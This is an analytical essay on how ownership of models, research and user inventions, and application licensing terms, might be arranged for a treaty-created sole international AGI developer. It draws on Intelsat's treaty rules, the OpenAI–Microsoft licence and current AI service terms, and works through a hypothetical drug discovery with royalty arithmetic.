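# Intellectual property and application licensing rules for a sole international AI developer

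## A single permitted AI developer and the rights it would have to allocate

Several writers on AI governance have proposed that only one organisation should have permission to build the most advanced artificial intelligence, and that many states should own or oversee it together. No such organisation exists. The proposals were prompted by questions of safety and power, but states that created this sole developer by treaty would also have to settle ordinary commercial questions. They would have to decide who owns its models, who owns what people invent with them, and on what terms companies may sell products that rely on them. These are questions of intellectual property, the body of law that gives people and organisations control over inventions, creative works and confidential information. The proposals contain very little on the subject, so most of the guidance has to come from existing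 patent law, AI contracts, and the treaties behind earlier joint projects such as the ITER fusion reactor and the satellite organisation Intelsat.

### Where the idea comes from

Plans of this kind go back to the atomic bomb. In 1946 a committee under the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal recommended international control of atomic energy, and the United States took a version of the proposal, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations. The Soviet Union refused to endorse it, fearing that it would preserve the American nuclear monopoly. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) list a similar international monopoly on AI among current ideas for averting an arms race, and note that it faces some of the same obstacles.

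*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) set out an early and fairly detailed proposal for a sole AI developer. The consortium would work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual work, and only it could train AI models above a set amount of computing power. Member states would forbid everyone else from doing so, require cloud-computing companies to block oversized training runs, and control exports of the specialised chips. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) divided development into three tiers. Only MAGIC could build systems above the top threshold, companies in the middle tier would work under MAGIC or a regulator it had certified, and nothing would change below the lower threshold.

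The higher the top threshold, the fewer companies would depend on the sole developer. Miotti suggested 10^24 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps of a training run), about the size of ChatGPT. Ordinary models have since passed that threshold. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B at roughly four and five times that amount. The draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets a threshold a thousand times higher than Miotti's. A software company could hardly train a competitive general model under Miotti's threshold and would need access to someone else's. Most companies could carry on as they do now under the draft treaty's threshold, and the licensing problem would be much smaller.

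A monopoly might also arise without a ban. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that could end up conducting most or all of the largest training runs, even though private developers could still legally attempt their own. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) raises the possibility that a single government's project would hold so much of the necessary computing power that outsiders would be banned in practice.

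Many people who worry about advanced AI reject the idea of a single permitted developer. Scher and colleagues would halt progress towards superintelligence altogether and keep today's applications available. AI 2040: Plan A, a July 2026 plan from the AI Futures Project, would instead have several companies in several countries reach comparable capability so that no one project built an overwhelming lead, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Even Forethought, the research group behind the draft treaty, has doubts. Its *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* gives a very uncertain best guess that centralisation would do net harm because it concentrates power. That objection bears directly on intellectual property, because a sole permitted developer that also owned whatever people made with its AI would hold much more power than one that only built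 the AI.

### Why companies would still build applications

Proponents mostly want to confine the training of very capable models, which they see as the dangerous step, to the single developer and leave the rest of the economy alone. Hausenloy and colleagues expect specialised systems for work such as medical imaging or fraud detection to continue unaffected. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* would narrow the monopoly further, to training runs that are both very large and aimed at AI that could automate AI research or chip design, or produce technologies on the scale of engineered pathogens. Companies outside the project could still do cutting-edge research and profit from it. Forethought thinks this would make the scheme easier for industry to accept and give excluded countries less reason to race.

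There is also a commercial reason. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes AGI as a general-purpose technology whose main uses will probably be commercial, ahead of military and scientific ones. Nobody has proposed that a treaty organisation write the software for every hospital, bank and factory in its member states, and one with a few thousand staff could not do it.

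Under the monopoly, a company could train a modest or specialised model of its own, and it would own that work as any software company does today. It could instead build its product on the sole developer's models, but it would then need permission and have to accept conditions. Only companies that do this, called application firms here, need licensing rules.

The sole developer's licences would have to serve as both sales contracts and security controls. Forethought concedes that third parties might turn a permitted model into a prohibited one with some further training. Governments already treat access as a security matter. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, warns that a small group increasingly decides on national-security grounds who may use frontier models, when, and on what terms. The commercial and security purposes of a licence can conflict. For example,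 a drug company wants the most capable biological model it can get, which may be the one that the security staff least want to release.

### Patents, copyright, trade secrets and licences

A patent gives its holder the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention in the state that granted the patent. The right lasts for a limited time, usually twenty years from the application. The invention must be new and not obvious to people who work in the field. In return, the applicant must publish a description that would enable a skilled reader to carry out the invention. Google, for example, holds a United States patent on the transformer, the network design behind most large language models.

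Copyright protects the expression of a work, such as a text, a picture or a computer program, against copying. It arises automatically when somebody creates the work, without an application, and does not protect the underlying ideas. Copyright clearly covers the source code that engineers write to train a model, so a rival may not copy that code but may write different code that does the same job. It is much less clear whether copyright covers model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because an automatic process sets them and copyright generally requires a human author.

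Trade secret law suits weights better. It protects valuable information for as long as its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so a company that keeps them on its own servers and sells only the answers has a secret worth protecting. A trade secret needs no registration and has no expiry date. However, the law covers only theft and breach of confidence, which leaves a large gap because the holder has no remedy against a competitor who works out the same thing independently.

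A licence is an owner's permission to use intellectual property on stated terms. For example, a software firm that pays to send requests to a model on OpenAI's servers, and accepts limits on what it may do with the answers, has a licence to use the model without owning or seeing it. The owner can normally refuse to grant a licence, but in some circumstances a public authority can grant one over the owner's objection. Lawyers call this a compulsory licence.

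### National patents and an international owner

No patent applies worldwide. A United States patent, for example, doesn't allow its holder to stop a factory in Brazil from making the invention. An inventor can file one international application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty that counts in more than 150 countries, but each national or regional office decides for itself whether to grant a patent. The European Patent Office examines applications centrally, but a traditional European patent becomes a bundle of national rights once the office grants it. A newer unitary patent covers a group of European Union states at once.

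TRIPS, a World Trade Organization agreement, narrows the differences between members' laws by setting minimum standards that those laws must meet. Hausenloy and colleagues cite it as an encouraging precedent because, they say, it allowed developing countries to obtain and produce lifesaving medicines. This reading is generous, since the core of TRIPS obliges members to grant patents, including on medicines, and the access Hausenloy and colleagues describe came largely through the agreement's exceptions.

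As a treaty organisation, the sole developer would have no territory and, unless its members created one, no patent office. To protect an invention in forty member states, it would have to obtain a patent with effect in each, pay to keep each in force, and ordinarily rely on national law and courts when somebody infringed. Its rights could differ between members, since states differ on what counts as an invention and on how far researchers may use a patented one without a licence. Its members could agree to recognise a common patent, but that agreement too would take effect only through their own legal systems. In any state where the organisation had no patent, local firms could read the published description and use the invention without paying.

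The organisation's intellectual property rights could also outlast its monopoly. Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that under most proposals to limit AI development, the limits would eventually end. A patent filed in the last year of a ten-year monopoly could last nearly two decades beyond it. The treaty would therefore need to specify who holds the organisation's rights after the organisation loses its monopoly or ceases to exist.

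### Three things to own

The question "who owns the AI?" runs together three kinds of property, with different claimants:

- The model and the research behind it. This covers the weights, the training code, the methods, and the records of what failed. Secrecy and copyright protect most of it. The claimants are the sole developer, its member states and any contractor that did the building.
- What users, or the model itself, invent. A new compound, alloy or chip layout belongs here. Patents matter most, and the claimants include the user who posed the problem and the developer whose model helped to solve it.
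- The products on top. An application firm's program for reading scans or drafting contracts has its own code, design and brand, which the firm will expect to keep.

One owner need not hold all three. The maker of a microscope owns its design, but not what a biologist discovers with it. The early proposals leave open whether this analogy holds for an instrument that does part of the inventing, so member states would have to decide. Hausenloy and colleagues would have MAGIC share scientific results with all members, since an extra recipient costs little or nothing, and distribute the gains from later general-purpose systems equitably. These rules about benefits are compatible with ownership by the organisation, by the member states jointly, or by private firms that pay a levy. Forethought's draft treaty is more definite, at least about the models, which the organisation would own.

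Some cases will fall into more than one category. Suppose a hospital group retrains the sole developer's model on its own patient records. The new weights combine the developer's work with the hospital's data, and nobody can separate the two afterwards. Or suppose a user asks the model for help with a slow program and receives a better way to train AI. The method is the user's invention, but it is also the kind of research the monopoly is meant to contain.

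### Why weights and computing power matter more than patents

Patents would do little to sustain the monopoly and could weaken it, mainly because applying for one usually makes the invention public. Hausenloy and colleagues worry that safety research might find ways to get the same capability from smaller models, and that publishing these techniques would make the largest models far more capable. They want the consortium to vet its research before sharing it even with scientists from member states. A patent application would defeat that precaution, because patent offices generally publish applications eighteen months after the first filing. Governments can order an application kept secret on defence grounds, but the United States does not grant the patent while the order is in force.

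Difficulty of enforcement is a more serious weakness of patents than expiry. Secret weights have no term, but a model may be obsolete long before a twenty-year patent runs out. A rival that used a patented training method inside a closed data centre would leave little evidence for a court, and damages awarded years later would not prevent the catastrophe that some people fear. By contrast, a state that controls the chips can stop the training run before it starts.

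Computing controls also close the gap in trade secret law, which ordinarily lets a competitor build an equivalent model from scratch. A moratorium would prohibit this. Inside the organisation, Hausenloy and colleagues would rely on physical isolation from the internet, confidentiality agreements that could carry prison sentences, and clauses that bar departing scientists from similar projects. Forethought suggests encrypting the weights and dividing them among the founding members, so that nobody could run the model unless two-thirds agreed. Such arrangements would do more than legal ownership to determine who can actually use a model, particularly if the state that hosts the machines falls out with the others.

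Secrecy and controls on computing power can still fail. A court can punish a thief who copies a set of weights but cannot make the file secret again. Computing power may also become a less reliable indicator of danger. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that more efficient methods could undermine their threshold, and Rendall and colleagues think that in the long run such improvements will probably let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware. Patents would not preserve the monopoly at that point, for the reasons already given.

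For a new drug, by contrast, patents protect the owner better than secrecy does. Once the drug is on sale, any competent chemist can analyse it and copy the active molecule, so the owner depends on patents to recover the cost of trials. Much of the conflict over patents is therefore likely to concern what people invent with the models. The sole developer's control of weights and chips does not determine who may manufacture those inventions.

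### A drug discovered across four states

A single discovery could easily involve several legal systems. Under Forethought's plan, for example, the project would hire companies to do the development and would spread its data centres across the founding members. In the following hypothetical case, all four states are members of the treaty.

A drug firm in state A pays for access to one of the sole developer's models. The model runs in a data centre in state B. A contractor from state C built it for the sole developer. The firm's chemists describe a disease target to the model and ask for molecules that might act on it. One suggestion is a compound that nobody has described before, and it performs well when the chemists make and test it. A manufacturer in state D wants to produce it.

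## Who owns the models and the research behind them

In the drug example, a contractor from state C built the model. Its engineers wrote the training code and worked out many of the methods. The sole developer paid for the work, but that alone would not necessarily make it the owner. In the United States and Britain, an outside firm that writes software generally keeps the copyright unless it agrees in writing to transfer it. If the treaty and the development contracts didn't say who owns the research, the contractors could own much of it.

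Member states could instead give everything to the organisation, or own it jointly themselves. They could also deliberately let the contractors own their work and require them to license it to the project. The choice would matter most when the parties were in dispute, for example because the organisation wanted to replace a contractor or a member state wanted to leave.

### Ownership by the organisation

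The best argument for giving everything to the organisation is that a single owner can keep the models under one set of controls. The organisation could change contractors without bargaining for code it had already paid for. No member state or company could license a model to someone the others distrusted, and an application firm would know whose permission it needed.

Under Forethought's draft treaty of January 2026, the organisation would own the intellectual property in its work, including the models that contractors such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind built for it. Companies could also buy shares in the organisation and receive part of its profits, so a contractor could still profit from the inventions it gave up.

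An organisation can own its models and still share them. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European laboratory that would publish its models while the risks were low. It would license the weights of riskier models to qualified firms in return for funding, and run the most dangerous ones itself and sell access. The chapter on model access has no rule on who owns the weights. But a laboratory can license weights only if it owns the rights or has permission to pass them on, so the plan seems to depend on the laboratory holding those rights in some form.

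The main objection to ownership by the organisation is that whoever controlled the organisation would also control everything it owned. A government or company that controlled enough votes could have the organisation transfer the models to it, and would not need to steal them. A leading laboratory might also refuse the work, or hold back its best methods, if the organisation would own whatever the laboratory contributed.

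### The votes needed to transfer the rights

Under the draft treaty, countries would vote in proportion to their shares in the organisation. The United States would hold 52%. Eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that refrain from unauthorised frontier training and from attacks on members. The organisation would sell the remaining 23% to other countries and to companies, but companies would have no votes.

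Most questions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Transferring intellectual property rights to a private company is a "major decision" and needs two-thirds of the vote. The United States and the other eight founders would together have 67%, a third of a percentage point more than required. Without support from non-founding countries, the United States would therefore need nearly all of the other founders to agree. If those eight held equal shares, a single refusal would reduce the total to about 65% and block the transfer.

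Selling shares to companies could upset this balance, but only if non-voting shares are excluded when calculating the two-thirds threshold, which Forethought does not specify. If they are excluded and companies buy the whole 23%, the American shares amount to 52 out of 77, or 67.5% of the vote. The United States could then transfer the models to an American company even if every other member objected.

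Forethought's main text guards against this by also requiring two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision, so the United States would have to persuade five others. The appendix, which contains the treaty text, omits this requirement. The main text gives only examples of major decisions, and the transfer of intellectual property is not among them. Forethought describes the proposal as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong, so this may be an oversight. In a signed treaty, it could determine whether one country can give the models away.

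It is also unclear what "passing" rights to a company would include. A sale of the models plainly qualifies, and an exclusive licence lasting as long as a model is useful has much the same effect. But even an ordinary licence passes some rights. The organisation could hardly do business if every licence needed two-thirds of the vote. If no licence did, the American majority could grant an exclusive one to a favoured company. The treaty could avoid both problems by requiring a two-thirds vote only for sales and exclusive licences.

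### Contractor ownership under Intelsat

Forethought based its plan largely on Intelsat, but its rule on inventions is very different from Intelsat's, which normally left them with the contractors that made them. Companies give up less under Intelsat's approach because they can sell what they invent in other markets. This should make them readier to contribute their best work and accept a lower price. The organisation needs only enough rights to run its own system and avoid depending on one supplier.

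According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and manage a global communications satellite system. COMSAT, a private company the American government had set up, ran the system and hired other firms to develop the technology. The United States began with about 60% of the votes, although important decisions also needed some allied support. It promised to renegotiate later in return for a quick agreement on favourable terms. The definitive agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40%. Competition from other satellite systems and fibre-optic cables later weakened the organisation, and its members privatised it in 2001.

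The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) made Intelsat the owner of its satellites. Article 17 of an accompanying Operating Agreement, signed by governments or the telecommunications bodies they had chosen, covered inventions. Intelsat was to acquire only the rights that it and its signatories needed for their common interests, and any rights it took from a contractor were to be non-exclusive.

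If a contractor invented a better amplifier while doing research for Intelsat, the contractor kept ownership, but Intelsat had to secure a right to learn about the invention without paying for it. Intelsat could pass the information to signatories and to others in member states, including the contractor's competitors. All of these recipients could use the amplifier free of charge in Intelsat's satellites and in the ground stations that worked with them. A company that wanted it for another purpose, such as radar, had to agree on fair and reasonable terms with the contractor or whoever else held the rights. Intelsat had to treat all signatories alike in what it disclosed and in the terms of use.

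If the new amplifier depended on an older invention of the contractor's, Article 17 required Intelsat to secure rights to that invention as well, on fair and reasonable terms. This duty applied only if the contractor had used the older invention directly in the work and was free to license it, and if others needed it to use the amplifier.

Intelsat's Board of Governors could relax these rules in exceptional cases, for instance if a contractor had already made a conflicting promise to another company in good faith and insisting on the usual terms would harm Intelsat. The board could also make an exception to contractor ownership if Intelsat needed patent protection in some country and the contractor could not or would not obtain it in time.

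### Why the satellite rules fit AI badly

Article 17 depended on a fairly clear line between the satellite system and everything else. An amplifier was part of the system when used in a satellite but not when used in a radar set. AI has no such natural boundary. The sole developer's system would train and run models, while the value to member states would come from medicine, engineering, finance and thousands of other uses. If "the system" were read narrowly, nearly all of these uses would be "other purposes", and application firms would have to negotiate with the contractor. If it were read broadly, anything a firm did through the sole developer's service would count as part of the system, and the contractor would have little left to sell.

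The narrow reading would also make "fair and reasonable" hard to apply. A company that disliked the price of an amplifier could often buy a different one, and prices elsewhere gave some idea of what was reasonable. Under the monopoly, nobody else could lawfully build a comparable model, so member states would be giving their contractor a private monopoly unless the treaty set the price or gave someone the power to review it.

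Disclosure is a more serious difficulty because Intelsat's rule allowed disclosure to companies throughout the member states, which would be far too wide for model weights or training methods. A manufacturer that received the design of a satellite component still needed a factory, a satellite and a rocket to make much use of it, but somebody who received model weights would need only enough computers.

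Equal treatment would be harder to maintain for the same reason. Petropoulos and colleagues would restrict partial members of their laboratory to less sensitive work and let only full members access the models in its higher security tier. This may be sensible, but it would deny partial members the equal disclosure that Intelsat promised its signatories. The sole developer could still promise every member equal terms for using a hosted model while keeping the weights and methods from most of them.

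Intelsat's division of property may be more useful than its disclosure rule. The organisation owned the satellites, and contractors owned the inventions that went into them. A similar division for AI would give the weights to the sole developer and leave the methods with the contractors. The contractors would have to license the methods to the project free of charge and keep them secret from everyone else. The sole developer could then replace a contractor without losing its models. However, a contractor would keep both the methods and the staff who understood them, so it would be well placed to build a rival model when the monopoly ended.

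Another proposal, open global investment, takes private ownership further. A company would develop AGI and sell shares to investors around the world, while remaining subject to its home state's laws. Governments and charities could own shares, but the company itself would presumably own the models, as technology companies do now. The plan includes legal devices to deter governments from expropriating the company, which would reassure investors, but the home state could still stop it from deploying a model. Foreign shareholders would have a claim on the company's profits but no comparable power over its technology.

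### Joint ownership by the member states

Many governments would want more than a claim on profits. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Martinet, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle-ranking AI powers pool their computing capacity, researchers and data. It warns that states which rely on American or Chinese models could have their service restricted or be denied the supplier's best systems. A state that depended on an international monopoly could fear the same. The strongest case for joint ownership is that a state that owned part of the model would have a legal right of its own and would not depend on the goodwill of the organisation or its largest shareholder.

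Joint ownership is difficult because national laws differ on what each owner can do without the others. In the United States, a co-owner of a patent can normally use the invention and license it to others without asking the remaining owners or sharing the proceeds. In Britain, a co-owner can use the invention but normally needs the others' consent to license it. Owners can agree on different rules, and a treaty would have to set them.

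If forty states jointly owned a powerful model and each could license it alone, an application firm refused by one state could apply to another, so the least cautious state would in effect set the security policy. If every licence needed unanimous consent, any state could stop the project from doing business. The states could decide by majority vote instead, but that would be close to having the organisation own the model.

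The need for secrecy makes joint ownership even riskier. A patent usually survives a co-owner's bad behavior, but if one of forty states holding a copy of the weights lets them leak, all forty lose the secret. A state that left the treaty could also claim it still owned its share and was entitled to a copy.

Intelsat owned its satellites, and each signatory held a financial interest in the organisation in proportion to its investment. A signatory that withdrew could receive money but not a share of the satellites themselves. Under the same arrangement, a member state that left the sole developer could receive compensation but not the model weights. States that mainly wanted assured access could have a treaty right to use the models, or could accept duties to license one another, as ITER's members do.

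Intelsat allowed some members to own equipment separately. Signatories could request satellites to serve their own territories, and Intelsat could own these only if every signatory approved. Otherwise, the signatories that requested them paid for and owned them. Similarly, a few member states might commission a model for their own languages or health systems. Separate ownership would be easier to justify if the model were too weak to need the monopoly's protection. If it were a version of the most capable model, its owners would hold nearly everything the sole developer was trying to secure.

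### What existing laboratories would bring

All of these rules become more complicated when work builds on existing technology, as the sole developer's would. Its contractors would probably be today's leading laboratories, which would bring models, training code, patents, data and a great deal of unwritten know-how. This is their background IP, meaning property they owned before the project or developed outside it, and the new models would depend on it from the first day.

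The sole developer could try to buy the laboratories outright, but this would be very expensive. Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion when OpenAI (2025) announced a restructuring in October, implying a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. Much of that value came from the prospect of building and selling better models, and a treaty that banned private frontier training would remove a good part of it. The laboratories would want the price from before the ban, but the sole developer could offer far less because it would be the only lawful buyer of many of their methods.

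A licence would be cheaper, and a contractor could accept one without giving up its existing business. The parties would still have to distinguish old work from new. Research partners commonly list their background IP at the start of a project, but a laboratory would not want to show its list to a competitor on the same project. An independent custodian could hold each list and open it only in a dispute.

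Even a good list would not always separate the two. If engineers trained a laboratory's existing model further at the sole developer's expense, the new weights would contain the results of both efforts, and the laboratory could argue that nobody may run them without its permission. The sole developer would therefore need a licence to the old model that lasted as long as anyone used its successors, even after the laboratory stopped working for the project. Article 17 would secure something like this, but only where the laboratory was free to grant it.

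### What the OpenAI–Microsoft licence had to settle

The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, its early investor and main supplier of computing power, shows how difficult such terms can be. For years, it said that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces this condition back to 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI's charter defined AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. According to press reports that Willison cites, a later agreement instead defined it as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors.

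OpenAI could originally decide for itself when it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI might declare this too early. In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration, and in April 2026 they revised the arrangement again. The table compares the terms they announced.

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
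|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity | Exclusive until AGI | Non-exclusive |
| Licence to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | No term announced |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, with a cap on the total |

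In its April announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the revenue payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and did not mention AGI. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. This is probably right for exclusivity and payments, the AGI-dependent terms that OpenAI and Microsoft replaced. It is less certain for the research methods, because neither company announced what had happened to that part of the licence.

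Member states could face a similar problem under Forethought's draft treaty, an interim arrangement that they would have to replace within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, whether AGI had arrived. If the United States expected to lose votes in the new agreement, as it did in Intelsat's, it would have an incentive to argue that AGI had not yet arrived, and countries hoping to gain votes would argue that it had. The 2045 deadline limits how long such a dispute could delay the new agreement. A fixed date alone would be simpler, but it might come long before or long after changes in technology made new terms necessary.

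The October terms also show that "the technology" is too broad a term for a licence. OpenAI separated its research, meaning the confidential methods for developing models, from the models' architecture and weights and the code for running and fine-tuning them. Microsoft's rights to the research could expire several years before its rights to the rest. Models that OpenAI intended only for internal use counted as research, and its consumer hardware was outside the licence. The sole developer's licences would need at least this much detail, since a contractor might agree to license the weights of an old model but resist disclosing how it planned to train the next one.

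The companies used the licence to restrict competing development as well. Microsoft could pursue AGI independently, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models would face limits on computing power. Those limits were well above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time. A contractor leaving the sole developer could accept a similar condition, which would still bind it by contract if its home state later withdrew from the treaty.

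OpenAI's commitments to Microsoft would also affect any work it did for the sole developer. As late as February 2026, Microsoft confirmed that it had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products. OpenAI might then have needed Microsoft's consent to license the same technology to an international project. Intelsat's board could take earlier promises of this kind into account. Microsoft's licence has since become non-exclusive, which makes this obstacle much smaller.

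Microsoft would still have its own access to OpenAI's models. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in April 2026 that the company had royalty-free use of a frontier model, with all the intellectual property rights, until 2032. If OpenAI became a contractor before then and kept ownership of the models it built for the sole developer, Microsoft could argue that its licence covered them and gave it free use of technology that forty states had paid for. Microsoft's claim would be weaker if the sole developer owned the new models, but it could still have rights in any older OpenAI technology inside them. The sole developer would need Microsoft to give up or limit its rights before OpenAI started work.

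## Inventions that firms make with the models

In the drug example, the sole developer's model suggested the compound, but the firm's chemists posed the question, then made and tested the molecule. A treaty could divide the rights in one of four ways:

- The firm owns the invention outright and pays only to use the model.
- The firm owns it but pays the sole developer a share of sales, called a reach-through royalty.
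- The firm owns it but must license it back to the sole developer, under a clause called a grant-back.
- The sole developer owns it.

All four assume that the law accepts the chemists as the inventors, which is uncertain when a model proposed the molecule.

### What customers own under current contracts

Today's business contracts give the customer close to outright ownership of the model's outputs. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer owns the outputs "as between the parties", and Anthropic transfers any interest it may have in them. OpenAI's 2025 services agreement has almost the same wording.

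The phrase "as between the parties" limits the clause to what the company and its customer can claim against each other. A neighbour who signs away a claim to a strip of land cannot sue you for it later, but the signature doesn't prove that the land is yours. Similarly, the contract creates no patent or copyright and does not bind anyone who didn't sign it. The drug firm would still need a patent in state D to stop the manufacturer there. The contractor from state C would not have signed the firm's contract either, so the sole developer would first need the contractor's promise to make no claim on users' inventions.

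Somebody else may already hold a patent on the compound. Anthropic promises to defend its customers against many intellectual property claims, but not claims over the use of a patented invention that appears in an output. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) exclude claims over outputs that the customer has modified or combined with other companies' products, which would probably leave most drugs uncovered. Under the same terms, material that the model retrieves from a connected application, such as a commercial database of compounds, belongs to neither the customer nor OpenAI.

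A model might suggest the same invention to more than one customer. OpenAI's 2025 agreement warns of this and gives each customer rights only to the answers it receives. Under their agreements with OpenAI, two drug firms could therefore both own the same molecule, but the patent would generally go to the firm that applied first.

Anthropic also transfers its interest only if the customer complies with the terms. A sole developer could abuse a condition like that by searching for a minor breach once a drug became valuable. Fines or suspension would be safer penalties for a breach than loss of ownership.

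### Outright ownership by the user

Owning an invention outright gives a firm the strongest incentive to invest. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) reports that about 90% of drug candidates fail in clinical trials. When OpenAI bought a drug-development platform in October 2026, it said that going from identifying a target to American approval takes roughly 10 to 15 years on average. A firm that pays for this development needs exclusive rights to the few drugs that succeed, and much of a twenty-year patent term may have passed before it sells anything.

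If a firm used the models to invent a drug, the sole developer would receive usage fees whether or not the drug worked. That income would be steady, but the developer would get nothing extra if the drug were very successful.

The manufacturer in state D would need the firm's permission if the firm had a patent there. Other drug companies could still ask the same model for a different molecule that acts on the same target, so a patent on one compound would not normally give the firm control over the treatment of a disease. However, a rich company could harm its rivals by querying the model about thousands of targets and applying for patents on the results. Patent offices ask for some evidence that an invention works, which would limit this, but testing may also become cheaper.

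### Reach-through royalties

With a royalty, the firm would pay the sole developer a share of its earnings from a drug only if the drug succeeded. This could suit a small company that cannot afford much computing power upfront. However, a royalty on sales makes clinical trials less attractive to the firm.

Suppose a firm's drug trials would cost $200 million and have a one-in-ten chance of success. A successful drug would bring in $4 billion and cost $1.5 billion to make and market. These figures are invented, and they ignore the long delay between spending and earning. Without a royalty, the firm would gain $50 million on average, which is a tenth of the $2.5 billion profit before trial costs, minus the $200 million for the trials.

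| Royalty on sales | Firm's average gain from running the trials | Developer's average royalty income |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | None |
| 5% | $30 million | $20 million |
| 10% | $10 million | $40 million |
| 15% | A loss of $10 million, so the firm drops the drug | None |

The firm breaks even at a royalty of 12.5%. At a higher rate it would drop the drug, so patients would go without it and the developer would collect no royalty. The developer could vary the rate from drug to drug, but it would have to know each firm's costs, which firms have good reason to exaggerate. Usage fees may discourage a firm from starting a search, but they do less harm at this stage because the firm has already paid them by the time it decides on trials.

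The royalty would not help the manufacturer in state D, which would still need the firm's licence and would probably pay more for it. Competitors that worked without the model would owe nothing. The firm would therefore be tempted to understate the model's role, and the firm and the developer could argue for years about whether a few early suggestions meant that the drug was discovered "with" the model.

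#### OpenAI's plans for value sharing

OpenAI raised the possibility of such payments in early 2026. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its finance chief, Friar (2026), predicted that "licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created". The Information reported that Friar then suggested at Davos that OpenAI could take a licence to a drug discovered with its technology.

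Kevin Weil of OpenAI soon explained that Friar had meant partnerships in which large organisations had shown interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*. OpenAI had none at the time, and any future one would be a bespoke agreement with a company that would not affect individual users. This statement of OpenAI's plans left room for royalties from businesses. However, OpenAI's standard agreement already gave business customers their outputs, so OpenAI would have needed new terms to charge them royalties.

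In February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a possible partnership in which OpenAI would pay for a drug company's use of its models and "get some royalty" on the discoveries, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026). PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Explores New Economics for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* adds that Altman had in mind work too expensive for customers to fund alone. Under this plan, OpenAI would act as an investor and lose its money if the drug failed.

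A developer can charge for outcomes without taking a royalty. OpenAI has let some large customers pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a customer-support request, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. A charge like this gives OpenAI no claim on what the customer later sells.

Albergotti (2026), in *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work*, doubted that drug companies would agree to give up a royalty in exchange for free AI. Albergotti wrote that AI-designed drugs tend to do better in early safety trials but are no more likely to win approval, and that the trials are what hold medicine back. Albergotti compared the deal to Stephen King giving up part of a book's earnings for free word-processing software. The comparison would be much less apt if models could predict which drugs would pass their trials, because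 the models would then supply much of a drug's value.

### Licensing inventions back to the developer

Patent owners sometimes require licensees to license back any improvements to the technology, an arrangement called a grant-back. An ordinary grant-back would cover a better training method that a user discovered, but not a drug that a firm invented using the model, because the drug does not improve the model.

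The case for a grant-back is good when a user discovers a method for training frontier models. Under the monopoly, the user could not lawfully train a frontier model with the method, and applying for a patent would make it public. The sole developer would be almost the only lawful customer and could keep the method secret. It should still have to pay the user, who might otherwise conceal the discovery or sell it to someone outside the treaty. If the developer could use the method only to build and run its own models, the grant-back would resemble Intelsat's free licence for use within the satellite system.

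A wider clause could cover everything users invent. If the sole developer could use the compound only for its own research, the drug firm would lose little and the developer would earn little. If the developer could also sublicense it, the manufacturer in state D could get permission from the developer and start production once the firm had proved the drug worked. The developer would earn fees and rivals would gain a product, but the firm would probably never run the trials, because it would have to compete with companies that had not paid for them.

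Wide grant-backs would do less damage where development is cheap. A software firm might still write a useful tool even if it had to share the result, and many other firms could then benefit. An exclusive grant-back would be harder to defend for any product, because it could stop the inventor from using or licensing its own work.

### Ownership by the developer

If the sole developer owned the compound, the drug firm would become something like a contract researcher. Paying for trials would increase the value of someone else's property, but the firm might still do it if it were promised an exclusive licence before the trials began. Universities often license their discoveries to drug companies this way.

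This rule would let the developer demand whatever a firm was willing to pay, so it appears to offer the developer the most income. But firms would keep their most promising problems away from the model, or use it and claim that their chemists had the idea, so the developer could end up with a large share of far fewer inventions.

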